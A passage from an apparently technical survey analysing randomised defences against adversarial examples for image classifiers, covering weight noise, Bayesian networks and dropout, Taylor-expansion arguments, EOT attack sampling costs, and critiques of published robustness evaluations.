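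The curvature correction can still affect the attack direction. The exact gradient is $e^{-\sigma^2x^2/2}\big(w\cos(wx) - \sigma^2x\sin(wx)\big)$. At a peak of $\sin(wx)$ the cosine is zero, so the mean-weight gradient vanishes and the correction alone determines the direction.

A two-layer linear network, $f = a^\top Bx$, behaves differently. If independent noise $u$ and $V$ perturbs the two layers, the average is

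$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a+u)^\top(B+V)x\big] = a^\top Bx + \mathbb{E}[u^\top V]\,x = a^\top Bx.$$

Independent noise leaves the mean output unchanged at any noise level, because the Hessian has nonzero entries only between weights in different layers, and those entries contribute zero on average. Noise correlated between the layers would shift the mean. Individual draws still vary a great deal. With two layers of one weight each, both weights equal to 1, and noise of standard deviation 1, a single draw gives the wrong sign 27% of the time. The EOT gradient still converges exactly to the noiseless gradient.

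ReLU networks combine features of both cases. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the noise does not change which units are on, each logit is a sum over paths through the network, and each path multiplies one weight per layer. The logit is then linear in each weight, so the diagonal of the Hessian is zero and the trace term vanishes if the noise is independent across weights. The higher-order terms average to zero for the same reason. The argument covers convolutional layers, where many positions share a weight, but not transformer attention layers, whose outputs are not linear in each weight.

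Any effect on the average logit must therefore come from units that switch on or off. If a unit's input is $a$ plus noise with standard deviation $s$, its average output is $a\,\Phi(a/s) + s\,\varphi(a/s)$, where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. At $a=0$ this is $0.40s$, whereas the noiseless unit outputs zero. At $a=2s$ it exceeds the noiseless output by less than $0.01s$. Only units close to their switching point contribute much, but their effect, which a second-order expansion misses entirely, is proportional to $s$ rather than $s^2$.

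The loss has a curvature term even when the logits do not. For two classes, let $p$ be the mean-weight network's probability for the true class and $v(x)$ the variance that the noise causes in the log-odds. With a fixed activation pattern and independent noise,

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(w+u)] \approx -\log p + \tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,v, \qquad \mathbb{E}[p(w+u)] \approx p + \tfrac12\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\,v.$$

Noise always raises the average of the losses. It also moves the predictive mean towards one half, unless $p$ is already one half. To this order, noise therefore makes a two-class network less confident without moving its decision boundary. With more classes the boundary can move, because noise may disturb some logits more than others.

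Near the boundary too, an attacker who maximises the average of the losses can therefore waste effort seeking inputs where the noise has more influence, even though this barely changes the predictive mean.

### Where the approximation can fail

The sine example shows that the noise must be small compared with the scale on which the function bends. A small $\sigma$ for each weight does not guarantee this in a network with many weights. If we replace $w$ in the sine with the sum of 40,000 weights, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.01, the noise in the sum has standard deviation 2. At $x=1$ the truncated formula then fails as badly as in the last row of the table.

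Gubri and colleagues added noise of standard deviation 0.005 to the weights of a ResNet-50 and justified their local approximation on the grounds that this number is small. But the remainder in their expansion depends on the length of the whole noise vector, which is about 25 because the network has 25,557,032 weights. That length does not necessarily make the approximation inaccurate. After the researchers recomputed the networks' normalisation statistics, the average of 50 noisy copies classified 76.17% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.14% for the original. Most random directions in weight space evidently change this network very little. The reliable way to check the approximation is to compare the formula with a sampled average at the inputs of interest, including the attacked ones.

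The expansion also requires the network to be twice differentiable in its weights, which ReLU networks are not at the points where units switch on or off. This matters little if few units are near those points, and the attacker can avoid the problem by sampling instead of using the expansion.

The formula with a fixed $\Sigma$ requires that the noise distribution not depend on the input. If the covariance depends on the input, the gradient gains another term, $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H\,\partial\Sigma/\partial x_i)$ for pixel $i$. If the mean does, the linear term no longer averages out. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) proposes a defence that violates this condition, because neurons with large activations are more likely to survive the pruning. EOT still works against this defence if the attacker differentiates the whole random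 computation.

Expanding around the average weights of a Bayesian neural network makes sense only if the posterior has a single mode. In the tiny network $a\tanh(bx)$, for example, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both compute $\tanh x$, so a posterior split equally between them has no uncertainty about the output. But the average weights are $(0,0)$, where the output and its gradient are zero for every input. Adding the curvature term changes the output estimate from $0$ to $x$, which is accurate only for small $x$. An attack that used the gradient of the mean-weight network would fail, even though any single draw from the posterior would give the exact gradient.

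EOT assumes that the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average. This equality fails if the defender averages hard votes. Each draw's vote is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even though the share of votes for a class changes smoothly with the input. An attacker can get around this by differentiating the probabilities behind the votes.

### Taylor terms as a training penalty

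Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023) used the expansion to train networks in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*. They started from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for differences between the outputs on a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$. In their version, both outputs come from a network with Gaussian weight noise (standard deviation 0.01 in the experiments). They expanded the outputs to second order in the noise, then split the penalty into separate penalties on the constant, linear and quadratic terms.

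They justified the split by Jensen's inequality, in the form

$$\mathcal{L}\Big(\sum_i a_i,\sum_i b_i\Big) \le \sum_i \mathcal{L}(a_i,b_i).$$

Jensen's inequality applies to averages, and convexity does not imply the same result for sums. The squared difference $(a-b)^2$ is convex, but if two pairs of terms each differ by 1, the squared difference between their sums is 4, while the separate squared differences add up to 2. The inequality also fails for the penalty that TRADES uses, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs' class probabilities. If two identical terms each have logits $(1,0)$ for one output and $(0,1)$ for the other, the divergence computed from the summed logits is 1.52, while the separate divergences add up to 0.92. The penalty that Jin and colleagues derived is therefore not a proven upper bound on the one they set out to minimise.

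Part of the split can be rescued for squared differences. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two outputs and $J_\Delta$ for its derivative in the weights. Because the noise has mean zero, the cross term disappears and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta + J_\Delta u\|^2 = \|\Delta\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|J_\Delta u\|^2.$$

The linear term averages to zero in the output, but it adds a variance to a squared penalty. The quadratic term has a nonzero mean, so its contribution to the penalty includes a cross term and is not just an added variance.

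The training procedure departs further from the derivation. Jin and colleagues replaced the linear and quadratic penalties with cross-entropies that compare the network's output with sums of differences between weight derivatives. The noise variance does not appear in these replacements, and a separate constant sets their strength. The method is best understood as a regulariser that encourages the clean and attacked images to respond similarly to changes in the weights. The evidence for it is experimental:

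| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.65% | 56.68% | 53.0% |
| With the linear term | 85.51% | 58.34% | 54.0% |
| With both terms | 85.98% | 58.47% | 54.2% |
| TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation | 85.17% | 59.64% | 56.2% |
| With the linear term | 86.10% | 61.47% | 57.1% |
| With both terms | 86.12% | 61.45% | 57.4% |

The lower half of the table adds adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network against harmful changes to its weights as well as its inputs. The linear term provided most of the gain in both halves. The quadratic term added 0.2 or 0.3 points under AutoAttack, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered the result for plain TRADES from 28.1% to 27.9%. Using both terms lengthened training by 42% and doubled memory use. On a VGG16 network, the gain over TRADES under AutoAttack was only 0.1 points.

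The algorithm returns the network with its plain weights $w$ and no noise, so the attacks were run on an ordinary deterministic classifier. The results suggest that noise can usefully guide training, but they don't test whether noise at prediction hides anything from an attacker.

The same is true of a related method in *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which extends a 2022 conference paper. The method starts from a PAC-Bayesian bound, a theorem that uses a distribution over weights to limit how much worse a classifier does on new data than on its training data. Earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds for attacked images assumed that the noise in each weight was independent. The S2O bound allows correlations and becomes tighter as they shrink. The theorem uses noise to analyse a deterministic network, and its proof requires that noise to leave the outputs nearly unchanged at least half the time.

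To estimate the correlations, the method uses the Laplace approximation, which applies a Taylor expansion to the logarithm of the posterior rather than to the network's output. The linear term is zero at the posterior's peak, and the quadratic term gives a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the loss Hessian. The full matrix is too large to store, so Jin and colleagues factorised it layer by layer, kept only the factor that depends on the previous layer's activations, and applied the penalty to the last layer alone. The theorem motivates the penalty, but getting from one to the other takes several approximations.

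On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the best setting under 20-step PGD raised robust accuracy from 52.77% to 55.11%, but the same setting raised it only from 47.1% to 48.3% under AutoAttack. A penalty three times as strong still beat the baseline under PGD, at 54.24%, but fell below it under AutoAttack, at 46.5%. Part of the improvement under PGD therefore comes from the weakness of that attack. At the best setting, the gap between training and test accuracy under PGD narrowed from 9.6 points to 6.4, as the theory would suggest.

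### Noisy weights in the attacker's hands

An attacker who cannot see the target network can attack a substitute and hope that the altered image also fools the target. Gubri and colleagues found that this succeeds more often when noise is added to the substitute's weights. They attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 50 steps, drawing fresh noise at each step, and tried the images on eight other networks. Success rates rose by 1.1 to 20.8 percentage points, depending on the target and on which of two distance measures was used. Against a separately trained ResNet-50, with each pixel changed by at most 4/255, success rose from 45.3% to 60.6%.

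The linearised gradient suggests why weight noise, which a defender hopes will confuse an attacker, can make the attack more general. Weight noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ adds noise with covariance $\sigma^2JJ^\top$ to the input gradient, concentrated in directions where small changes to the weights alter the gradient most. An attack that succeeds despite this variation depends less on the details of one network. Gubri and colleagues found no improvement when they instead added unstructured Gaussian noise directly to the gradient, at any size they tried.

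Their main method replaces Gaussian noise with a set of weights collected during extra training at a high learning rate. This gives a test of the expansion in a less local setting. If $w_1,\dots,w_K$ are the collected weights and $\bar w$ is their average, the linear terms sum to zero, so the average gradient should be close to the gradient at $\bar w$. Gubri and colleagues concluded that the single averaged network is a good approximation to the whole set. It was a much better substitute than the original network, but the full set was better still:

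| Target network | Original substitute | Averaged weights | Full set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.3% | 84.9% | 95.4% |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5% | 44.2% | 69.3% |
| Inception v1 | 10.4% | 31.5% | 58.1% |

These are success rates against other networks, so they do not measure the error in the gradient directly. Still, gaps of 10 to 27 points indicate that the averaged network loses much of what the varied weights provide when the weights are this spread out.

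### Tests of plain weight noise

Dhillon and colleagues tested Gaussian weight noise as one of several baselines for their pruning defence. They took a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and either added zero-mean noise to each weight or multiplied each weight by a random factor with mean 1. The attacker used FGSM with gradients averaged over sampled noise. Neither kind of noise gave a significant improvement at any level they tried, and increasing the additive noise lowered accuracy on attacked images. These results agree with the expansion, since small noise leaves the averaged network close to the original and large noise damages it. FGSM is a weak attack that takes only one gradient step, so a defence that fails against it is unlikely to stop an attack that takes many such steps.

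*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2018) reported large gains from noise of standard deviation 0.01. The attacker computed the altered images on the noiseless network, and a noisy copy then classified them. The main test used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change (in Euclidean length) that makes the network choose a given wrong class. A confidence setting determines how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the others. The undefended networks scored at or very near 0% at every setting.

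| Confidence of the attack | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one noisy copy | 69.7% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ten noisy copies | 62.4% | 50.4% | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-10, average size of the change | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, one noisy copy | 66.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, ten noisy copies | 73.3% | 31.6% | 5.1% | 0% |
| MNIST, average size of the change | 1.59 | 1.91 | 2.21 | 2.84 |

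At confidence 0 the attack stops as soon as the image crosses the boundary, so almost any disturbance can push it back. Raising the confidence to 5 removes nearly all the protection, but requires a change to the image that is 54% larger on CIFAR-10 and 20% larger on MNIST.

A simple model reproduces the first three CIFAR-10 results for one noisy copy. In this model, the noise shifts the wrong class's lead by a Gaussian amount, with the same distribution for every image. An average shift of 1.4 towards the correct class, with a standard deviation of 2.7, matches the accuracies at confidence 0 and 5. The model then predicts 0.1% accuracy at confidence 10, where Zhou and colleagues measured 0.2%. Without the average shift, only about half the images would return to the correct class at confidence 0. The standard deviation corresponds to the linear term of the expansion, and the average shift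 to curvature or to units switching on and off. The model does not explain the rise to 7.1% at confidence 20.

The results for ten noisy copies are not reliable evidence of extra protection. On MNIST at confidence 5, a single copy never classified an image correctly, yet the group of ten was right on 31.6% of images. A group cannot vote for the right class if none of its members does, so the groups cannot have used the same noise as the single copies. The expansion also gives reason to expect that averaging would bring the classifier closer to the mean-weight network, which the attack had already fooled.

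Zhou and colleagues also used a ten-step PGD attack that aimed for a chosen wrong class. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 0.03$, a noisy copy of the network kept 77.5% accuracy and the undefended network kept 43.5%. At $\epsilon = 0.08$, the figures were 58.6% and 15.8%. The attack was weak, because the undefended network still got 15.8% right at such a large $\epsilon$. A stronger attack would probably reduce the noisy copy's accuracy far below 58.6%.

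The two sets of experiments are compatible. Dhillon and colleagues gave the attacker the noise distribution and found no benefit. Zhou and colleagues got their strongest results with an attacker who ignored the noise and crossed the boundary by the smallest possible margin.

### Attacking the mean-weight network

If the leading term of the expansion dominates, an attacker should be able to skip sampling. Däubener, Frank and colleagues tested this in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), using convolutional BNNs trained by variational inference on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They set every weight to its posterior mean, ran FGSM on the resulting network, and gave the altered images to the BNN, which averaged its predictions over 50 weight draws.

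The mean-weight gradient attack was about as strong as FGSM with five sampled gradients on MNIST and seven on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST it took 88 milliseconds per batch, compared with 366 for FGSM with five samples. FGSM with more samples was stronger, so the mean-weight gradient is a faster approximation to EOT but can't fully replace it.

Däubener and colleagues also compared gradient signs with a reference computed from 100 draws. The mean-weight gradient matched the reference on about 70% of pixels, where chance would give 50%, and did better than a gradient from one, five or ten draws. These networks are close to the ReLU example because they used independent Gaussian weights and leaky ReLU units, which pass on a small fraction of negative inputs, and the attack's loss was a difference of logits. If the activation pattern and the rival class were the same in every draw, the mean-weight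 gradient would equal the expected gradient exactly. The disagreement on the other 30% of pixels must come from changes in either, sampling error in the reference, or images where one of the gradients was zero.

Repeating the step with PGD on the mean-weight network did not help, because the attack overfitted to that network and did worse against the BNN overall. PGD with sampled gradients was generally stronger than the mean-weight attack. This is plausibly because the expansion's error varies with the input, so an attack that takes many steps on $f(x,w)$ alone tends to end where $f(x,w)$ exaggerates the damage to the averaged network. Sampling at each new position corrects for this. Zhou and colleagues' images at confidence 0 had the same weakness, since they fooled the noiseless network by too small a margin to survive a small disturbance.

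The pruning defence gave a different ordering. Dhillon and colleagues compared an iterative attack that averaged ten draws of the pruned network with the same attack on the original, unpruned network:

| Largest change per pixel, out of 255 | Original network under attack | Pruned network, attack on the pruned network | Pruned network, attack on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
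| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

The attack that ignored the randomness did more damage at every size. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this to the noise in the sampled gradients. The sampled attack also moved one brightness level per step and stopped after at most four steps at these sizes, so it had little chance to average out the errors. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later broke the defence with the same number of draws per step. An attack on the noiseless network is therefore a useful check on an EOT evaluation. If it does better than the sampled attack, the sampled attack needs more draws or more steps.

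## Separate random draws for the attacker and the defender

An attacker who averages enough gradients learns the expected gradient, but the defender then classifies the altered input with new draws of the weights. Däubener and Fischer based the strongest theoretical case for stochastic defences on this difference. They argued that more draws by the attacker strengthen the attack but can never fully remove the effect of the randomness, because the attacker cannot know which network will make the prediction. Their equations can be used to test that conclusion.

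### Margin, gradient and angle

Suppose the attacker computes a change $\delta$ from one set of draws, and the defender classifies $x+\delta$ with the average output over another set. Let the margin $m_c(x)$ be the defender's average output for the true class minus its average output for a rival class $c$. The margin falls fastest in the direction $g_c = -\nabla_x m_c(x)$. The theorem requires both sets of draws to classify the original input correctly.

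If every output is linear in the input, a first-order expansion around $x$ is exact:

$$m_c(x+\delta) = m_c(x) - g_c\cdot\delta = m_c(x) - \|g_c\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\alpha_c,$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the angle between $g_c$ and $\delta$. The prediction survives exactly when this margin stays positive for every rival class. If the cosine is zero or negative, no step in the attacker's direction can ever produce class $c$. Otherwise, the condition for surviving is

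$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m_c(x)}{\|g_c\|\cos\alpha_c}.$$

For an ordinary network attacked along its own margin gradient, the cosine is 1 and the right-hand side is the distance to the decision boundary. With separate draws, the two gradients almost never point in the same direction, so the cosine is below 1 and the boundary is further away in the attacker's direction. Däubener and Fischer considered this extra distance the advantage of randomness. Large margins and small gradients also help, as they do in ordinary networks.

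Real networks are not linear, so a second theorem covers outputs whose gradients change at a limited rate. A function is $L$-smooth if moving the input by a distance $d$ changes its gradient by at most $Ld$. The first-order expansion of such a function is wrong by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|^2$, and subtracting this worst-case error gives

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m_c(x)}{\|g_c\|\cos\alpha_c + \tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|}$$

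as long as the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, the prediction is safe. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a curved boundary may bend out of the attacker's way.

Däubener and Fischer defined $L$ for each class output separately, but their proof applies it to the margin, which is a difference of two outputs and can curve twice as fast. Replacing $\tfrac{L}{2}$ with $L$ corrects the theorem but weakens its guarantee. For example, suppose $f_y = 0.75 - x^2/2$ and $f_c = x^2/2$, each with $L=1$. At $x=0$ the margin is 0.75 and its gradient is zero, so a step of length 1 counts as safe under the published condition, but the margin after that step is $-0.25$.

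### Six networks under attack

Däubener and Fischer tested the theory on six networks. Four classified Fashion-MNIST and had two hidden layers of 128 units. One of these was a BNN trained by variational inference. Another, called an infinite mixture, also had a distribution over its weights but was trained with a maximum-likelihood objective. The other two added Gaussian noise to the input, with variances of 0.05 and 0.1. For CIFAR-10, they trained two wide residual networks that kept dropout on at prediction, with rates of 0.3 and 0.6.

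The main attack took a single gradient step of fixed Euclidean length, using between 1 and 1,000 draws, and the defender averaged 100 draws. More attack draws lowered robust accuracy, up to a point that depended on the network. Going from 100 to 1,000 draws made very little difference against the BNN, while five draws did almost as well as 100 against the network with a dropout rate of 0.3. On CIFAR-100, the researchers fitted a Gaussian posterior to the last layer of an adversarially trained network. Its robust accuracy was 48.0% against one draw, 45.0% against five and 43.9% against ten.

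Each of the two conditions was checked by counting how many of 100 images satisfied it under an attack with ten draws. For small changes to the images, the share satisfying the linear condition was close to the actual robust accuracy. Because the condition uses the defender's own draws, this agreement confirms that the networks are nearly linear near an image but does not measure how much the hidden draws contributed.

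The smooth condition was far too strict, and the share of cases that met it fell towards zero as the attack grew. For this test, training with input noise of variance 0.1 limited $L$ to at most 20. The BNN's outputs are probabilities, so its margin cannot exceed 1. Even with a margin of 1 and a gradient of zero, the curvature term $10\|\delta\|^2$ equals the margin at an attack length of 0.32, or 0.22 with the corrected constant. Many of the other Fashion-MNIST experiments used a length of 1.5.

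### How a longer gradient offsets the angle

The cosine alone is a poor measure of protection. Suppose an input has two pixels and the margin's expected downhill gradient is $(1,0)$. Each draw adds either $(0,3)$ or $(0,-3)$ to it, with equal probability. An attacker with unlimited draws moves along $(1,0)$. The defender's gradient is then $(1,3)$ or $(1,-3)$, at 72° to the attack, so the cosine is only 0.32. But the defender's gradient has length 3.16 instead of 1. The product of length and cosine is 1, so the attack removes as much margin as it would from a noiseless network with gradient $(1,0)$.

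Däubener and Fischer proved the general version of this. Write $u = \delta/\|\delta\|$ for the attack direction and $\mu$ for the expected value of $g_c$ over draws. Because the attacker's and defender's draws are independent,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|g_c\|\cos\alpha_c\big] = \mathbb{E}[g_c\cdot u] = \mu\cdot\mathbb{E}[u].$$

The left-hand side is the average loss of margin per unit of step length. It depends on the expected gradient and the attack direction, but not on how many draws the defender uses. Däubener and Fischer used the identity to explain why the defender can choose that number freely.

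The same identity weakens their claim about the attacker. With an exact attack, $u = \mu/\|\mu\|$ and the average loss of margin is $\|\delta\|\,\|\mu\|$, the same as for a deterministic network that always outputs the average. The cosine stays below 1 however many draws the attacker takes, but the defender's longer gradient compensates for this.

This conclusion holds without the linear approximation. Whenever the attacker chooses a change $\delta$ without knowing the defender's draws, the average of $m_c(x+\delta)$ over those draws equals the averaged network's margin at $x+\delta$.

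The defender's remaining advantage is that the expected gradient $\mu$ can be short, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. This protects the classifier only if the margin does not shrink by the same factor. In the sine example the margin did shrink by that factor, because noise flattened the output without moving the boundary.

The number of defender's draws provides an experimental test. If hidden draws protected the network, predictions from one draw should be more robust than predictions from 100, whose average is nearly deterministic. Däubener and Fischer attacked each network with 100 draws and repeated the measurement ten times:

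| Network | Clean, 1 draw | Clean, 100 draws | Attacked, 1 draw | Attacked, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN | 83.0% | 85.2% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Infinite mixture | 79.2% | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 | 87.0% | 88.6% | 36.2% | 35.9% |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 85.8% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Dropout 0.3 | 92.1% | 92.7% | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| Dropout 0.6 | 92.7% | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

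No network was clearly more robust with one draw than with 100. The largest gain from using one draw was 0.9 points, which is about the size of the variation between repeated measurements. Only the infinite mixture showed a clear change, and it was more robust with 100 draws. The averaged networks therefore account for nearly all the accuracy that survived this attack.

Däubener and Fischer also found that networks with more variable predictions were more robust. A shorter expected gradient may explain part of this, since the gradient was 16% shorter with dropout at 0.6 than at 0.3. But it was only 3% shorter for the infinite mixture than for the BNN, while the infinite mixture's robust accuracy was 11 points higher. Some of that gap probably arose because the attack on the infinite mixture was weak. The infinite mixture often gave probabilities so close to 1 that the gradient vanished, and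 an attack on its averaged logits was more effective. Using averaged logits did not strengthen the attack on the BNN.

### When a single draw decides

The identity concerns the average margin, but a defender who uses one draw is correct only when that draw's margin is positive. Suppose that, after the attack, the margin of a random draw is Gaussian with mean $\bar m$ and standard deviation $\tau$. A single draw is then correct with probability $\Phi(\bar m/\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is 31% when $\bar m = -0.5\tau$, where the averaged network is wrong, and 69% when $\bar m = 0.5\tau$, where the averaged network is right.

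Single draws therefore correctly classify some images that the averaged network gets wrong and misclassify some that it gets right. Over a whole test set, these effects can largely cancel, which is consistent with the small differences in the table. Single draws help the defender mainly when the attack narrowly fools the averaged network on many images.

The case for hiding the draw looks much stronger when the baseline is an attacker who knows it. In the two-pixel example, such an attacker could move along $(1,3)$ and remove 3.16 units of margin per unit of distance instead of 1. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) gives the corresponding formulas for a limit of $\epsilon$ on each pixel. To first order, one change shared by all draws can raise the expected loss by at most $\epsilon\|\mathbb{E}g\|_1$, where $g$ is the loss gradient and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Tailoring the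 change to each draw could raise it by up to $\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|_1$. If each pixel's gradient has a mean of 0.1 standard deviations, the second bound is eight times the first.

Hiding the draw is therefore valuable if the defender would otherwise use a single network with known weights, but it adds little if the defender could publish a good approximation to the averaged network. Both comparisons are legitimate. Däubener and Fischer conclude that an attacker cannot fully undo the randomness by taking more draws, but this holds only for the comparison with a single network.

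A fresh draw for every query also lets an attacker resubmit the same input until one draw produces a wrong prediction. Lucas and colleagues computed the effect for randomised smoothing by resubmitting the same test images without any optimisation. Accuracy over repeated attempts fell below that of a version with fixed noise, even when each prediction was a vote over 100 noisy copies.

### How many draws an attack needs

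The expected gradient may be expensive to estimate. Consider a pixel whose gradient has a mean of 0.1 standard deviations, with Gaussian noise. Because averaging $k$ draws divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$, the sign is correct with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{k})$. If all pixels are alike, an attack with signed steps gets a share $2\Phi(0.1\sqrt{k})-1$ of the best possible first-order gain, because wrong signs cancel right ones:

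| Draws averaged | Sign correct | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 400 | 98% | 95% |

The number of draws needed grows with the inverse square of the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. A pixel with a mean of 0.05 standard deviations needs 1,600 draws to reach 98%. At 400 draws per step, a 40-step attack takes 16,000 gradient calculations per image. That is a lot of computation for an evaluator, but the attack is still possible in principle.

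Published measurements allow a rough estimate for whole gradients. Let $V$ be the total variance of a one-draw gradient, summed over pixels. Write $\rho = V/\|\mu\|^2$ for the ratio of noise to signal. If the noise spreads over many directions, the average of $k$ draws has length close to $\|\mu\|\sqrt{1+\rho/k}$. A step along it then achieves about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/k}}$$

of the effect of an equally long step along the exact expected gradient. Under the same assumption, the cosine between two independent one-draw gradients is about $1/(1+\rho)$, so one measured cosine is enough to estimate $\rho$.

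For Däubener and Fischer's networks, $\rho$ can be calculated from the average gradient length and average standard deviation per pixel. For a diffusion-based defence, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports a mean correlation of 0.08 between gradients under two fixed noise patterns. Ye and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.43 for a classifier with plain input noise, and 0.001 after training it to handle that noise.

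| Randomised network | $\rho$ | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain input noise (Ye and colleagues) | 1.3 | 65% | 94% | 99% |
| BNN (Däubener and Fischer) | 2.9 | 51% | 88% | 99% |
| Diffusion-based cleaning | 11 | 29% | 69% | 95% |
| Infinite mixture (Däubener and Fischer) | 28 | 18% | 51% | 88% |
| Trained response to input noise (Ye and colleagues) | 1,050 | 3% | 10% | 30% |

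These figures come from averages over images and are accurate only to an order of magnitude. They are consistent with the finding that the BNN's accuracy fell little further after 100 draws. They also help explain why the correlation between the EOT gradient and a fixed draw's gradient was only 0.17 for the diffusion defence. With $\rho$ at 11, even the exact expected gradient would have a correlation of only about 0.29 with a single draw's gradient. Roughly six draws would give a correlation of 0.17, so more draws could have improved the attack, but no attacker without advance knowledge of the noise could have come near a correlation of 1.

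The last row shows the risk of evaluating a defence with few draws. Ye and colleagues tested their defence without its filter and measured robust accuracy of 74.9% with five draws per step, 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30. Thirty draws would recover only about a sixth of the best effect of a single step, so we can't tell from these figures where the decline would end. A large $\rho$ can also mean that the expected gradient itself is short, in which case even an exact attack would achieve little. Only a much larger number of draws can distinguish between these explanations.

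### Averaging across steps

PGD draws new weights at every step, so even an attack with one draw per step uses many different networks. Däubener and Fischer's 100-step attack used 100 networks with one draw per step and 500 with five. Large fixed steps average out little of the noise from these draws, as the original test of Adv-BNN showed, and smaller steps average out more.

The next table compares four ways of using 1,000 gradient calculations in the earlier example of a pixel whose gradient has a mean of 0.1 standard deviations. The mean is assumed to stay constant, and $\epsilon = 8/255$. The last column gives the pixel's average shift as a share of the full harmful shift.

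| Draws per step | Steps | Step size | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2/255 | 26% |
| 10 | 100 | 2/255 | 65% |
| 50 | 20 | 2/255 | 88% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.2/255 | about 84% |

Many small steps with one draw each do almost as well as a few large steps with 50 draws each. Many large steps with one draw each do worst. Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ and halves them if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* describes. Smaller steps also make the attack average over more draws.

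*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes an attack on a classifier with heavy random preprocessing. The attackers started with 500 PGD steps, a number they judged helpful for dealing with the randomness. They gained most by removing an operation that had masked the gradients. They then reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 11.3% by using more PGD steps, up to 100 draws per step and a different loss.

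Averaging across steps also complicates a common check, which compares EOT with ordinary PGD. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found EOT no stronger than ordinary PGD against its own stochastic defence, and took this as evidence that the ordinary gradients were reliable. Reliable gradients could explain the result, but ordinary PGD would also match EOT if it ran long enough to average over the random draws, or if both attacks used too few draws.

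### Recent sweeps over the number of draws

Evaluations still commonly use five or ten draws per step, which is sometimes enough. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the attackers prepared images on a diffusion-based substitute and tested them on other classifiers. Five draws made the attack substantially stronger than one, but ten added little more and took much longer to run.

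*DRIFT* is a case where five draws were far too few. This defence places one of four small trained filters, chosen at random, in front of an ordinary classifier. The randomness is in the choice of filter and the weights are fixed, so the system is not a BNN. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, robust accuracy kept falling as the attacker took more draws:

| Largest change per pixel | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
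|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At 4/255, the limit used for the main results, increasing the attack's draws from five to 20 lowered the defence's accuracy by 19 points. The published comparison with other defences includes a figure of 64.2% for this network, measured against a five-draw attack that also approximated the filters' gradients.

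The attacker doesn't need random sampling here because, with only four filters, the expected gradient is a weighted sum of four terms that can be calculated exactly with one gradient per filter. This takes less computation than five random draws, which miss at least one filter 77% of the time if all four are equally likely. Even with 20 draws, the number of times each filter appears has a standard deviation of about 39% of its mean. An attack using the exact gradient would probably reduce robust accuracy below 38.6%.

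The number of draws appears to matter less for the oscillatory network in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Its weights are also fixed, and its randomness comes from the starting states of coupled units that influence one another over several updates. The researchers varied the number of PGD steps but not the number of draws. With five draws per step on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 79.8% after 10 steps to 76.1% after 100. Under AutoAttack with 20 draws, it was 76.6%.

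A variant with no randomness, trained with slightly different settings, scored 76.8%, so the random starting states contribute little to the measured robustness. A simpler attack, which used images prepared on an ordinary ResNet-50 without any access to the oscillatory network, reduced the network's accuracy to 70.6%, lower than either gradient attack did. An attack with full access should do at least as well as a transferred one, so 76.6% overstates the network's robustness. The similar score without randomness suggests that the gradient attacks handle the oscillatory dynamics poorly, which extra random draws would not fix.

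## Noise whose size and direction are trained

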